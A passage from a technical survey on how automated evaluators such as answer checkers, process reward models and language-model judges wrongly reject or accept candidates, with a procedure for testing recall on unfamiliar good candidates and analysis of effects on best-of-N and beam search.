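The tests differed, so the directions of the evaluators' errors are easier to compare than the sizes. Four of the ten evaluators erred more often by rejecting, and six by accepting. Evaluators of the same type can err in opposite directions. GenPRM-7B and ThinkPRM-7B are both process reward models that write out their reasoning, but GenPRM-7B rejects nearly half of the correct steps, while ThinkPRM-7B accepts nearly half of the incorrect ones.

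### What the evaluator compares a candidate with

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker rejects too much or accepts too much depends more on what it tests and who built it than on the family it belongs to. Their examples suggest that checkers that accept a candidate only if it matches something tend to reject good candidates that take an unexpected form. The examples also suggest that checkers that reject a candidate only if they find a fault tend to accept bad candidates whose faults nobody thought to look for.

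Rule-based answer checkers, the clearest case of matching, compare a final answer with a reference using rules for what counts as equal. Gupta and Joshi report that on math problems, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general science questions they accept 35% to 58% of right answers, presumably because people can word those answers in more ways. An audit of 226,000 responses that such checkers had rejected found that 38.5% were correct. Most of the wrong rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation. These checkers aren't learned evaluators, but they show how an evaluator can reject a good candidate just because nobody anticipated its form.

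Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs to look for faults, usually err by accepting too much. When researchers expanded the tests in a well-known set of programming problems 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, because the original tests had passed programs that failed on inputs they did not cover. But tests can also reject too much, depending on who writes them. In another audit, tests that language models wrote to repair such gaps were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution. An author with one solution in mind may well test for its incidental details, and such tests reject correct programs that lack those details.

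Learned evaluators can reject too much or accept too much. Gupta and Joshi find that language models acting as verifiers tend to accept, and that responses verifiers disagree about are usually wrong. Specialized verifiers are more accurate than general models but fail to recognize valid variants of an answer.

Evaluators can be far too ready to accept. Researchers gave language-model judges responses that contained no solution, only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrongly accepted 80.6% of them, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. A lone colon is very unlike an ordinary solution, so unfamiliarity doesn't always lead to rejection. Judges may accept these responses because there is no wrong step to object to.

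The survey mainly covers checks with a definite right answer, and most of its training studies are about math. It leaves out reward models fit to human preferences, except where they help explain verifier errors, so its finding about whether evaluators reject or accept too much may not apply to those models.

### Verifiers that solve the problem first

A verifier that isn't given a reference answer may write its own. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both to write solutions and to judge them, on 12 benchmarks of math, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, without seeing the right answer. To measure a problem's difficulty, the researchers had every model attempt it 64 times and averaged the success rates.

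As problems got harder, the verifiers accepted fewer of the right answers, but their ability to catch wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifiers in this study rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

In one example, GPT-4o, acting as a verifier, rejected a small model's correct answer to a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two matching balls among the six in his bag, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o's response noted that two of the six possible picks would work but then gave the probability as 1/5.

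To find out how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 right answers at each difficulty level and looked at GPT-4o's verdicts on them. A second language model searched GPT-4o's reasoning for mistakes that GPT-4o made while trying to solve the problem itself. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. The other 60.9% must have had different causes or contained mistakes that the second model missed.

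If a verifier only compared a candidate's final answer with its own, it would accept right answers as often as it solved the problem. A verifier that solves a problem one time in ten would reject nine right answers in ten. Multiple-choice questions can make its verdicts worse than chance. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer. If wrong candidates are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts the half that match its own choice. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, is 25%, while guessing would give 50%. Zhou and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why balanced accuracy fell below 50% on hard verbal reasoning problems.

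A verifier that compares a candidate's answer with its own is less likely to reject an unusual method than an unusual answer. If the answers match, the verifier will probably accept even a strange argument, whether or not it is sound. The risk of wrongly rejecting a candidate is greatest when the verifier couldn't have reached the candidate's answer itself.

The same verifiers also accept too much when the solutions come from a strong generator. Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Solutions from weak models often contain contradictions. The verifier detected one in a small model's solution about adding two primes, which gave 2 plus an odd prime as odd, later counted the same case as even, and ended with the claim that the sum is always even. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators made fewer such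 surface errors. In their case studies, the stronger generators' wrong solutions carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

So the same verifier can err in a different direction when developers replace the generator. With a strong generator, the verifiers accepted nearly all correct answers and a great many wrong ones. That comparison used only problems that every generator had solved at least once, which leaves out the hardest ones.

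Among the models tested, which were mostly released in 2024 and 2025, balanced accuracy on hard math problems leveled off at about 65% even as verifiers became more capable. Two models that reason at length before answering and a model with 235 billion parameters also accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder. Newer models can solve many of these problems, so their wrongful rejections should begin with harder ones. They would still wrongly reject some correct answers at the edge of what they can solve, where a new result is most likely to fall.

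### Evaluators that score each step

Most of the process reward models in the table accept too much, which Agrawal and colleagues trace partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a large collection of math solutions that people labeled step by step, 73.1% of the steps are right but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. A single mistake makes a solution wrong, even though the steps before it still count as right.

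An evaluator of steps and an evaluator of complete solutions, both trained on this dataset, could therefore respond to unfamiliar material in opposite ways. If each fell back on its average label, a step would score about 0.73, which looks like approval, and a complete solution would score about 0.14, which looks like rejection.

How a system combines the step scores can again change whether it rejects or accepts too much. Suppose a solution has ten unfamiliar steps and each gets the fallback score of 0.73. A system that uses the lowest step score would give the solution 0.73 and accept it. A system that multiplies the scores would give it 0.73 to the tenth power, or about 0.04, and reject it. Multiplying also penalizes long solutions, because each uncertain step lowers the product.

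The share of correct steps cannot explain every case. Agrawal and colleagues write that process reward models in general give too much credit, but in their own results GenPRM-7B leans toward giving too little.

They also tried to reduce wrongful acceptances with PRISM, a training method that replaces separate labels with comparisons between a right and a wrong continuation of the same partial solution. To get more wrong continuations without new human labels, they took later steps from the same solution and presented them too early. In a quadratic equation, for example, the final root might appear before the simplifications that lead to it.

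This training cut the share of wrong steps that Qwen-PRM-7B accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps it rejected from about 4% to 13%. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because they think wrongly accepting a step does more harm in search and training than wrongly rejecting one. They do not report which right steps the new model rejects. Some may come from unusual solutions, because the added examples teach the model to mark down a true statement that arrives too soon, and a solution that legitimately skips ahead looks the same.

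Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, examined a related kind of optimism. They treated a process reward model's score for a partial solution as the probability that a given language model would go on to reach the right final answer, and compared it with how often the language model succeeded over repeated attempts. They tested six language models on MATH500 and on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They describe MATH500 as in-distribution and the AIME problems as out-of-distribution.

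The scores were too high on both sets, and for five of the six language models the calibration error was larger on the competition problems. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1, expected calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.51, and almost all of the squared error came from overestimates. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest model, whose error fell from 0.28 to 0.24. That model solved only 0.4% of the competition problems, so an error of 0.24 means the evaluator gave its attempts an average score of roughly 0.24, evidently lower than it gave the stronger models' attempts.

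An evaluator can overestimate the chance of success without wrongly accepting a bad step. A correct first step in a competition problem may deserve a high score for correctness, even though a weak model will almost never finish the solution from there. Park and colleagues point out that the process reward model's input doesn't identify which language model will continue. Some of the measured overestimate therefore comes from treating a score for the work so far as a forecast of whether a particular model will succeed.

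Correcting the forecast can create the opposite problem. Park and colleagues retrained the evaluator's output layer on measured success rates, which reduced the error for Llama-3.2-1B on the competition problems to 0.004. Because that model rarely succeeds, accurate forecasts for it are nearly all close to zero, and a rare start that would have worked may score about the same as the others.

### Judges that favor familiar text

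Perplexity is a direct measure of how familiar a text is to a language model. It measures how improbable the text's words are under the model, given the words before them. Text that the model might easily have generated has low perplexity.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) investigates why language models favor their own writing, using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared responses from two models. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

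The researchers then grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human raters chose each one. Four of six open models favored the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the responses. Self-preference may therefore be partly a preference for familiar text, since a model's own output is usually familiar to it.

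The evidence is a correlation, and Wataoka and colleagues had no perplexity figures for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference. But it suggests that a judge comparing two responses could reject a good but unexpected one, without finding anything wrong with it, because the other is more predictable.

Translation is a cleaner test because it changes how familiar a text is while keeping its meaning roughly the same. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges multiple-choice questions in 15 languages, each with one right and one wrong answer. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in African ones. When only one answer was in English, most judges leaned toward it whether or not it was right, even though the instructions told them to ignore the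 language.

Perplexity accounted for only part of this. When one judge compared English and Chinese answers, its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at between −0.3 and −0.4, so perplexity explains about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding language to the statistical model improved its fit, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity measurements contain noise, which could make the separate effect of language look too large.

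Familiarity with English doesn't decide every comparison either. When the question was in another language, M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual use, nearly always favored the answer in that language over the one in English. A judge's training can evidently change which kind of answer it favors.

More explicit criteria do not remove self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges for yes-or-no verdicts on individual requirements that a program could check. They compared how often each judge passed its own failed outputs with how often it passed failed outputs from unrelated models. On programming problems, GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models.

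The size of the effect varied widely. On the same problems, the ratio was about 1.7 for two Claude models and 0.83 for Qwen3-235B, whose difference from 1 could be due to chance. On an instruction-following benchmark, most ratios were only slightly above 1. In a set of medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own outputs (a ratio of 0.71).

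These ratios measure only wrongful acceptance, so they show that some judges are lenient with their own failures but not whether the same judges reject good work from elsewhere. The leniency may also have a cause other than a preference for familiar text. A model that misunderstands a requirement when it writes a program could misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the program. Whatever the cause, a judge that gives its own failures extra credit can rank them above better candidates from other sources. On the medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own performance about 4 points higher than a group of judges did, which could decide a close comparison between leading models.

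### Difficulty and unfamiliarity are different things

An evaluator might reject a correct candidate because it is difficult to check or because it is unfamiliar. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand is familiar but difficult, and the evaluator may make a mistake in its own calculation. If the candidate is a simple argument in an invented notation, the evaluator may fail to interpret it correctly. A more capable evaluator should help with the first problem, while the second may call for training data that includes other notations.

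Most of the studies above cannot separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. Zhou, Xu and colleagues defined difficulty by how often models solved a problem, and a problem can have a low success rate because it is long, intricate, or unlike anything in the training data. Park and colleagues treat the competition problems as unfamiliar, but those problems were also harder for the six language models, which solved between 0.4% and 14% of them, compared with 23% to 80% of the MATH500 problems. Either difference could have made the scores less accurate.

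Different evaluators can err in opposite directions on hard problems. The verifiers in *Variation in Verification* rejected more right answers, while the process reward models that Park and colleagues tested gave scores that were too high. This is probably because the evaluators work differently. The verifiers often produced their own answer and compared it with the candidate's. The process reward models scored partial work, which can look sound before it is clear whether it leads to the right answer.

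Of these studies, the comparison of languages is the most direct evidence about unfamiliar candidates, because it changes the form of an answer while keeping the question and the correct choice the same. The perplexity study by Wataoka and colleagues is the next most direct, because it measures familiarity itself and uses human preferences as a rough control for quality. The problems in the AceMath-7B-RM case were easy, so that model's rejections could be another example if an unfamiliar style caused them.

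All of this evidence concerns unfamiliar wording, language or style. None of these studies compared how evaluators judge familiar and new ideas in correct solutions of equal difficulty, so predictions about new ideas have to be based on how the evaluator works.

The table gives a best guess at how four evaluators would treat two proofs of a hard lemma. The first is correct and uses a method absent from the evaluators' training data. The second is similar but has a subtle gap.

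| Evaluator | Correct proof, new method | Similar proof with a subtle gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scores whole proofs, after training on 2% good examples | Probably rejects, because the score falls toward 0.02 | Probably rejects, for the same reason |
| Scores steps, after training on mostly right steps, and uses the lowest score | Probably accepts | Probably accepts |
| General language model, judging the proof alone | Accepts if the writing is coherent and no step looks wrong | Probably accepts, if a strong generator wrote it |
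| General language model, choosing between this proof and a standard one | May choose the standard proof, which is more predictable | May choose the standard proof, and would be right |

None of the four reliably separates the sound proof from the flawed one. The evaluator that scores steps would accept the new method, but probably without detecting that the method works.

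## Testing an evaluator on good but unfamiliar candidates before use

Before using an evaluator, developers can test it on candidates that they know are good but that differ from its training data, and count how many it accepts. They also need to include bad candidates of the same unfamiliar kinds, because otherwise an evaluator that accepts everything would pass with perfect recall.

### Step 1: Collect good candidates unlike the training data

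Good unfamiliar candidates can come from the training data, from later work, from newly confirmed solutions or from rewrites of familiar candidates.

Developers can build this test from the training data by removing a whole family of candidates, such as every proof that relies on a probabilistic argument, and retraining the evaluator without it. They train a second copy on a dataset of the same size that includes half of the family, then test both copies on the other half. Both copies judge the same proofs, so difficulty can't explain a gap in recall. If the gap is larger than the usual variation between training runs, it comes from familiarity. Most of the studies described earlier could not separate the effects of difficulty and familiarity.

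This method needs no new labels, but it tests a training recipe using copies of the evaluator, not the copy that goes into use. If the copies start from a pretrained language model, that model was probably trained on many probabilistic arguments. Removing these arguments from the labelled data then makes them only partly unfamiliar, and the test may miss a fault that a truly new method would expose.

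Developers can use candidates that appeared after the training data ended to test the same evaluator they plan to use. SyntheFormer, for example, was tested on later crystals. But most new work is routine, so high recall on later candidates may only mean that the field has changed little. Later successes are also a biased sample, because nobody knows which untried candidates would have worked.

New solutions that experts, experiments or formal proofs have confirmed are the closest match to the candidates at risk of being wrongly rejected, because they can contain new ideas. They also take a lot of work to obtain. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automated grading on university-level proofs, required more than 1,000 hours of work from 48 experts. The experts had to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference solution. Without such a rule, their labels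 could contain the same preference for familiar methods that the test is supposed to detect.

Confirming that candidates are good can also filter out the strangest ones. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of proofs by language models, human judges could decline to grade proofs they found too convoluted or outside their expertise. They flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain, but the ones they declined may well have been the most unusual. Gupta and Joshi point out a different limitation of formal proof, which is that the proof checker Lean certifies only the formal statement, and that statement may not express the intended problem.

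Testing an evaluator on solutions known to be correct can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a learned grader that gave near-zero scores to some fully correct proofs. The language model that wrote them had begun with a wrong approach, then started again and found a valid proof. The learned grader counted the abandoned attempt, while human graders judged only the final argument. A test set containing only proofs without false starts would have missed this fault.

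The easiest way to get good but unfamiliar candidates is to rewrite known good ones. For example, renaming the variables in a correct program makes it look less familiar but leaves it correct. Because the rewrite contains the same idea as the original, a change in score must come from the change in form, but the test can't show how the evaluator scores a new idea.

### An audit that used rewrites

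*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) uses rewrites to audit four configurations of common math answer checkers. These checkers are rule-based, but the same procedure works on any evaluator that returns a verdict.

1. Xin gathered 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,000 were synthetic, to cover forms such as sets and intervals that are rare in the usual datasets.
2. A program applied 43 transformations to them. Some preserve the meaning by construction, such as adding a period after a fraction, so any rejection is certainly wrong and no person has to judge it. Others change the meaning, such as altering a number by one, so any acceptance is certainly wrong.
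3. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of input it claims to handle, and counted crashes separately from rejections.

The audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string comparison | 95.2% | 100% |
| Exact, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% |
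| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% |

The two configurations of the Math-Verify software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Both accepted 1/2 written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction with a period at the end.

The three-stage checker in the second row never rejected a right answer, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. A system that records a crash as a score of zero would count those as rejections. Testing the checker on wrong answers revealed another fault that right answers alone could not have shown. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when the number was smaller, because it tolerates a relative error of one in 10,000.

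The percentages in the table depend heavily on which rewrites Xin chose. About half of the rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation. Math-Verify's default setting rejected 37.2% of those and only about 3% of the others. Without the synthetic answers, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%, and the top two checkers swap places. Xin did not estimate how often language models write answers in these forms, so the percentages don't measure how often checkers wrongly reject answers in ordinary use.

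### Rewrite tests of learned evaluators

Learned evaluators often read long texts, which makes it harder to guarantee that a rewrite keeps its meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 apparent failures from rewrite tests. Only 62% were real, and the most common cause of false alarms was a faulty rewrite.

A strict filter helps keep rewordings that change the meaning out of the test. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested models that watch a robot and score its progress toward a written goal from 1 to 5. They reworded the goal, kept the recording the same, and discarded any rewording that at least one of three language models objected to. In a sample of 210 rewordings, this removed 24 of the 25 that people thought had changed the meaning, along with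 17 that people had considered fine.

The models' scores became less consistent as the rewording moved further from the original. Jeung and colleagues measured the share of recordings that a model scored as a failure under one wording and a success under another. For GPT-5.1, the share was 15.3% when they replaced words with synonyms, 20.4% when they restructured the sentence, and 30.0% when they described the goal as an end state instead of an action, or the reverse. For the smaller of two reward models trained specifically on robot recordings, the share rose from 3.4% to 8.6%. The three tests used different sets of recordings, so part of the increase may have another cause.

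A learned evaluator may also be right to give a clumsy rewrite a lower score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) therefore applied the same kind of change to a good response and a worse one, and checked whether the good one still scored higher. They tested ten leading reward models with 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs. In its math problems, every right response put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Comparing scores this way suits reward models, whose scores are only meaningful relative to each other, but it can't show whether the good response lost points or the bad one gained them.

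Verifiers that compare answers also have trouble with equivalent forms. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated equivalent answers to science questions and had experts confirm the labels. GPT-5 correctly judged 82.6% of the math items in their full benchmark, but scored below 50% in both math and physics on a set built from equivalent forms. The researchers favored items on which language models had disagreed, so GPT-5 would do better on a typical batch.

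Some evaluators pass this kind of test. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) rephrased and padded math solutions, and the scores from two process reward models changed by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. However, one of the two, a Qwen model, also kept its scores high when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question. An evaluator can therefore be stable under rewriting because it is insensitive to much of the content.

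Developers should also keep the rewrites used in the test out of the training data. *CompassVerifier* (2025), for example, describes a verifier whose training data includes one to three alternative notations for each answer. Testing it on those same notations would measure recall on familiar candidates.

### Step 2: Measure unfamiliarity without using the score

Developers need to know how unfamiliar each candidate is, and they can't take that from the evaluator's score, since they want to see how the score changes with unfamiliarity. One approach is to turn every candidate into a list of features with a separate pretrained model and measure its distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

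d(x)² = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Here f(x) is the candidate's feature vector, μ is the average feature vector over the training set, and Σ is the covariance of those features. A difference from μ counts for more in directions where the training examples vary little. The raw distance is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it to a percentile. A candidate at the 99th percentile is farther from μ than 99% of the familiar candidates that the developers held back from training.

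The features should come from a separate model because the evaluator's own features may not distinguish a new kind of candidate from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Dogs overlapped with cats in the classifier's features, and the Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unfamiliar than a known image only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A separate model can also miss unfamiliar candidates. Li and colleagues found that the features that best reveal one kind of unfamiliar image can do worse on another, so it is worth repeating the measurement with a second feature model.

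Another approach is to train a classifier to tell test candidates from the evaluator's training data, as Kang and colleagues did. They used equal numbers of each and, for images, a linear classifier on a pretrained network's features. The classifier's output for a candidate estimates the probability that it came from the test set. That candidate must be held out when the classifier is trained, because with 20 test candidates and several hundred features, even a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly by memorizing them.

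A classifier can also separate the sets for an unimportant reason, such as a difference in file formatting. Kang and colleagues mention a related problem. If the test set is a narrow slice of the training data, such as only the short geometry proofs, the classifier will find it easy to recognize even though the evaluator knows such proofs well. The distance measure would show that these proofs lie close to the training data, so the two methods check each other. (Some systems also compute distances while the evaluator is running, to decide which candidates need a stronger judge.)

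### Step 3: Plot recall against unfamiliarity

The developers now sort the good candidates into groups by unfamiliarity and calculate the evaluator's recall in each group, using the cut-off they intend to use in practice. They plot recall alongside the share of matched bad candidates that the evaluator accepts. A matched bad candidate has the same method, format, length and difficulty as a good one but contains a real error. The easiest way to make one is to break a good candidate deliberately, but errors introduced this way can be unusually easy to spot, so some of the bad candidates should be a generator's own failures.

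In the invented results below, all three evaluators perform equally well on familiar candidates.

| Evaluator | Familiar: good / bad accepted | Somewhat unfamiliar: good / bad accepted | Very unfamiliar: good / bad accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 5% / 0% |
| B | 83% / 1% | 88% / 60% | 95% / 93% |
| C | 83% / 1% | 76% / 3% | 70% / 6% |

B has the highest recall of the three on very unfamiliar candidates, but it also accepts nearly all the bad ones. A and B both barely distinguish good candidates from bad there, and only C is still useful.

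Real evaluators can behave like B. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model judges one correct and one incorrect program for each of 200 problems in each of five programming languages, then replaced the variable names with random strings of letters. On Python programs, this raised the share of correct programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 64.2% to 73.0%, but it also raised the share of incorrect programs accepted from 19.3% to 31.0%, so the judge's overall performance did not improve. The result also goes against the simple expectation that a judge is more likely to reject strange-looking code.

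When recall is low, developers should check how the evaluator ranks the unfamiliar candidates among themselves. Suppose the good ones score about 0.04 and the bad ones matched to them score about 0.01. The evaluator rejects them all, but its scores still separate good from bad, so the cut-off is too high for this group. If good and bad candidates are mixed throughout the ranking, no cut-off will separate them.

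An evaluator might correctly judge a new approach to a familiar problem but fail when the problem is new, so it also helps to test unfamiliar problems separately from unfamiliar responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) did this for reward models by shifting the prompt, the response or both.

### What the averages leave out

Overall accuracy barely changes when the wrongly rejected candidates are rare, as the earlier worked example showed. Xin's audit shows how a small group can go unnoticed in a total. Math-Verify's default setting rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets, about the same rate as for spacing and punctuation. But there were only 634 rewritten sets, so they accounted for 3.8% of its failures.

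Average calibration error can also be misleadingly low because overestimates and underestimates within a bin cancel out. In the worked example, the 974 rejected candidates add only 0.0025 to the expected calibration error when treated as one group. Calculating the gap separately for familiar and unfamiliar candidates raises their contribution to about 0.03, or twelve times as much.

The same cancellation appears in the robot study. To measure accuracy, Jeung and colleagues average a model's scores over all wordings of a goal before comparing the result with the true progress. By that measure, GPT-5.1's error stayed at about one point on the five-point scale for all three kinds of rewording, while the share of recordings with contradictory scores doubled.

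### Step 4: Look at the scores themselves

A histogram of scores for the good unfamiliar candidates shows how far below the cut-off the rejected ones fell, which recall does not. A rejected candidate might have scored 0.4 or 0.0001, and where the scores cluster is a clue to the cause. Plotting logits works better than plotting scores, because scores of 0.02 and 0.0001 land in the same bar on a scale from 0 to 1, but their logits are −3.9 and −9.2.

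| Where the scores pile up | What it suggests | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the base rate | The evaluator has fallen back on the average label | Score some nonsense, which should land in the same place |
| Near zero, well below the base rate | Training taught the evaluator that such candidates are bad, or it is extending a trend | Retrain with bad examples from another source, or look for other unfamiliar candidates near 1 |
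| Spread around the middle | The evidence is mixed, or training was balanced and 0.5 is the fallback | Compare with matched bad candidates, which should score lower if the evaluator has real evidence |

If only one training example in a thousand was good, the base rate is 0.001, and scores that fall back to it will appear to be at zero on an ordinary histogram. A reward model trained on comparisons has no base rate, so developers can instead plot how far each response scores above or below ordinary responses to the same prompt.

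Developers should also compare the mean score with the share of candidates that are good. For the unfamiliar candidates in the worked example, that share was 0.20, but the mean score was between 0.02 and 0.03. This comparison needs a batch straight from the generator, with every unfamiliar candidate labeled, because developers choose the share of good candidates when they assemble a test set by hand. They can still measure recall on a hand-assembled set, because recall uses only the good candidates. Once the evaluator is in use, developers can get similar batches by sampling its rejections.

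### Step 5: Decide how many candidates are enough

If an evaluator accepts 1 of 20 good unfamiliar candidates, its estimated recall is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. If the true recall were 25%, a result this low would still occur about one time in forty. Twenty candidates are therefore enough to show that recall is far below the 83% measured on familiar ones, but too few to tell whether it is 2% or 20%.

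The number needed depends on the question. The figures below assume 95% confidence and candidates that are independent of each other.

| Question about good unfamiliar candidates | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Is recall below 83%, if it is really about 5%? | 5, with at most 1 accepted |
| Is recall above 90%? | 29, all accepted |
| Is recall above 95%? | 59, all accepted |
| What is recall, to within 10 points? | About 100 |
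| What is recall, to within 5 points? | About 400 |
| Has recall dropped from a well-measured 80% to 70%? | About 140, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop |

The figure of 59 is used because, if recall were only 95%, the chance of the evaluator accepting 59 good candidates in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. To estimate recall to within d on either side, developers need at most about 0.96/d² candidates, so halving the margin takes four times as many. Likewise, to show that the evaluator accepts fewer than 5% of the matched bad candidates, developers need to see it reject 59 in a row.

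Testing with rewrites takes fewer candidates because each rewrite can be compared with its own original. If rewriting made no difference on average, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. If six verdicts changed, the chance that all six went the same way, such as from acceptance to rejection, would then be only 3%.

Similar candidates provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If candidates come in clusters of m and the verdicts within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of candidates divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among checker failures on eight attempts at the same problem, though they note that the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 80 attempts, eight at each of ten problems, provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

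The number of families tested limits what developers can conclude about families they haven't tested. Suppose they pick five at random, test each thoroughly and find that the evaluator fails on none of them. At 95% confidence, it could still be failing on as many as 45% of the families they picked from, and testing more candidates from the same five would not lower that figure.

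## What wrongful rejection does to selection and search

In selection and search, a program usually keeps the candidates that an evaluator scores highest and discards the rest, so a candidate's rank matters more than its score. If the program keeps only one proof, it will keep a good one scored 0.02 when every other attempt scored 0.01, but discard a good one scored 0.90 when a flawed one scored 0.91.

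### Picking the best of many samples

Best-of-N selection returns the highest-scoring of N complete solutions, as Cobbe and colleagues did with 100. Coverage, the chance that at least one of the N is correct, can only rise as N grows. But the chance of returning a correct solution can fall, because each extra sample may be a bad candidate that outscores the good ones.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for this chance:

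P(N) = N · p · E[H^(N−1)]

Here p is the share of candidates that are good, H is the fraction of all candidates that a given good one outscores, and E averages over the good candidates. Suppose 1% of a generator's solutions are good, and each good one outscores about 90% of all its solutions.

| Samples | At least one is good | The system returns a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
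| 100 | 63% | 0.003% |

A set of 100 samples probably includes a good candidate, but about ten others outscore it. If good candidates always ranked last, the system would return one only when all N samples were good. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the success rate approaches the share of good candidates among those with the very highest scores, so good candidates further down the ranking eventually stop affecting it.

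Some systems instead pick at random among the candidates that score above a cut-off. If the evaluator never accepts a bad candidate and is equally likely to accept any good one, wrongful rejections only increase the number of samples needed. With recall of 5% instead of 83%, for example, the system must draw about 17 times as many samples to get the same number of accepted good ones. But if the generator can solve a problem only by a method that the evaluator always rejects, the system will never accept a correct solution, however many samples it draws.

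An evaluator's overall agreement with human or reference scores is a poor guide to how well it ranks candidates for the same problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt. The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better responses than others. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

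Ties caused much of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the responses directly recovered 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. An evaluator that gives every unfamiliar candidate the base rate would create similar ties, but direct comparison would help only if the evaluator can tell those candidates apart.

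### Pruning partial solutions

Beam search discards partial solutions along the way, whereas best-of-N selection waits until solutions are complete. The generator proposes K partial solutions, the evaluator scores them, and the search keeps the top b. The generator then proposes K/b next steps for each one kept, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. This saves computation when the scores are right, but discarding a partial solution also discards every solution that could have followed from it.

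Wrongful rejections compound over successive pruning steps. Suppose each step keeps at least one valid path with probability 0.95, given that one has survived so far. After ten steps, the chance that a valid path remains is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Chance of keeping a valid path at each step | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% |

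The calculation assumes that all problems carry the same risk. Suppose instead that nine problems in ten are familiar and never lose their valid paths, while the tenth is unfamiliar and has a 50% chance of losing them at each step. The average survival rate at the first step is still 0.95. After ten steps, 90% of all searches survive, compared with 60% when the risk is equal, but only about one in a thousand searches on unfamiliar problems survives.

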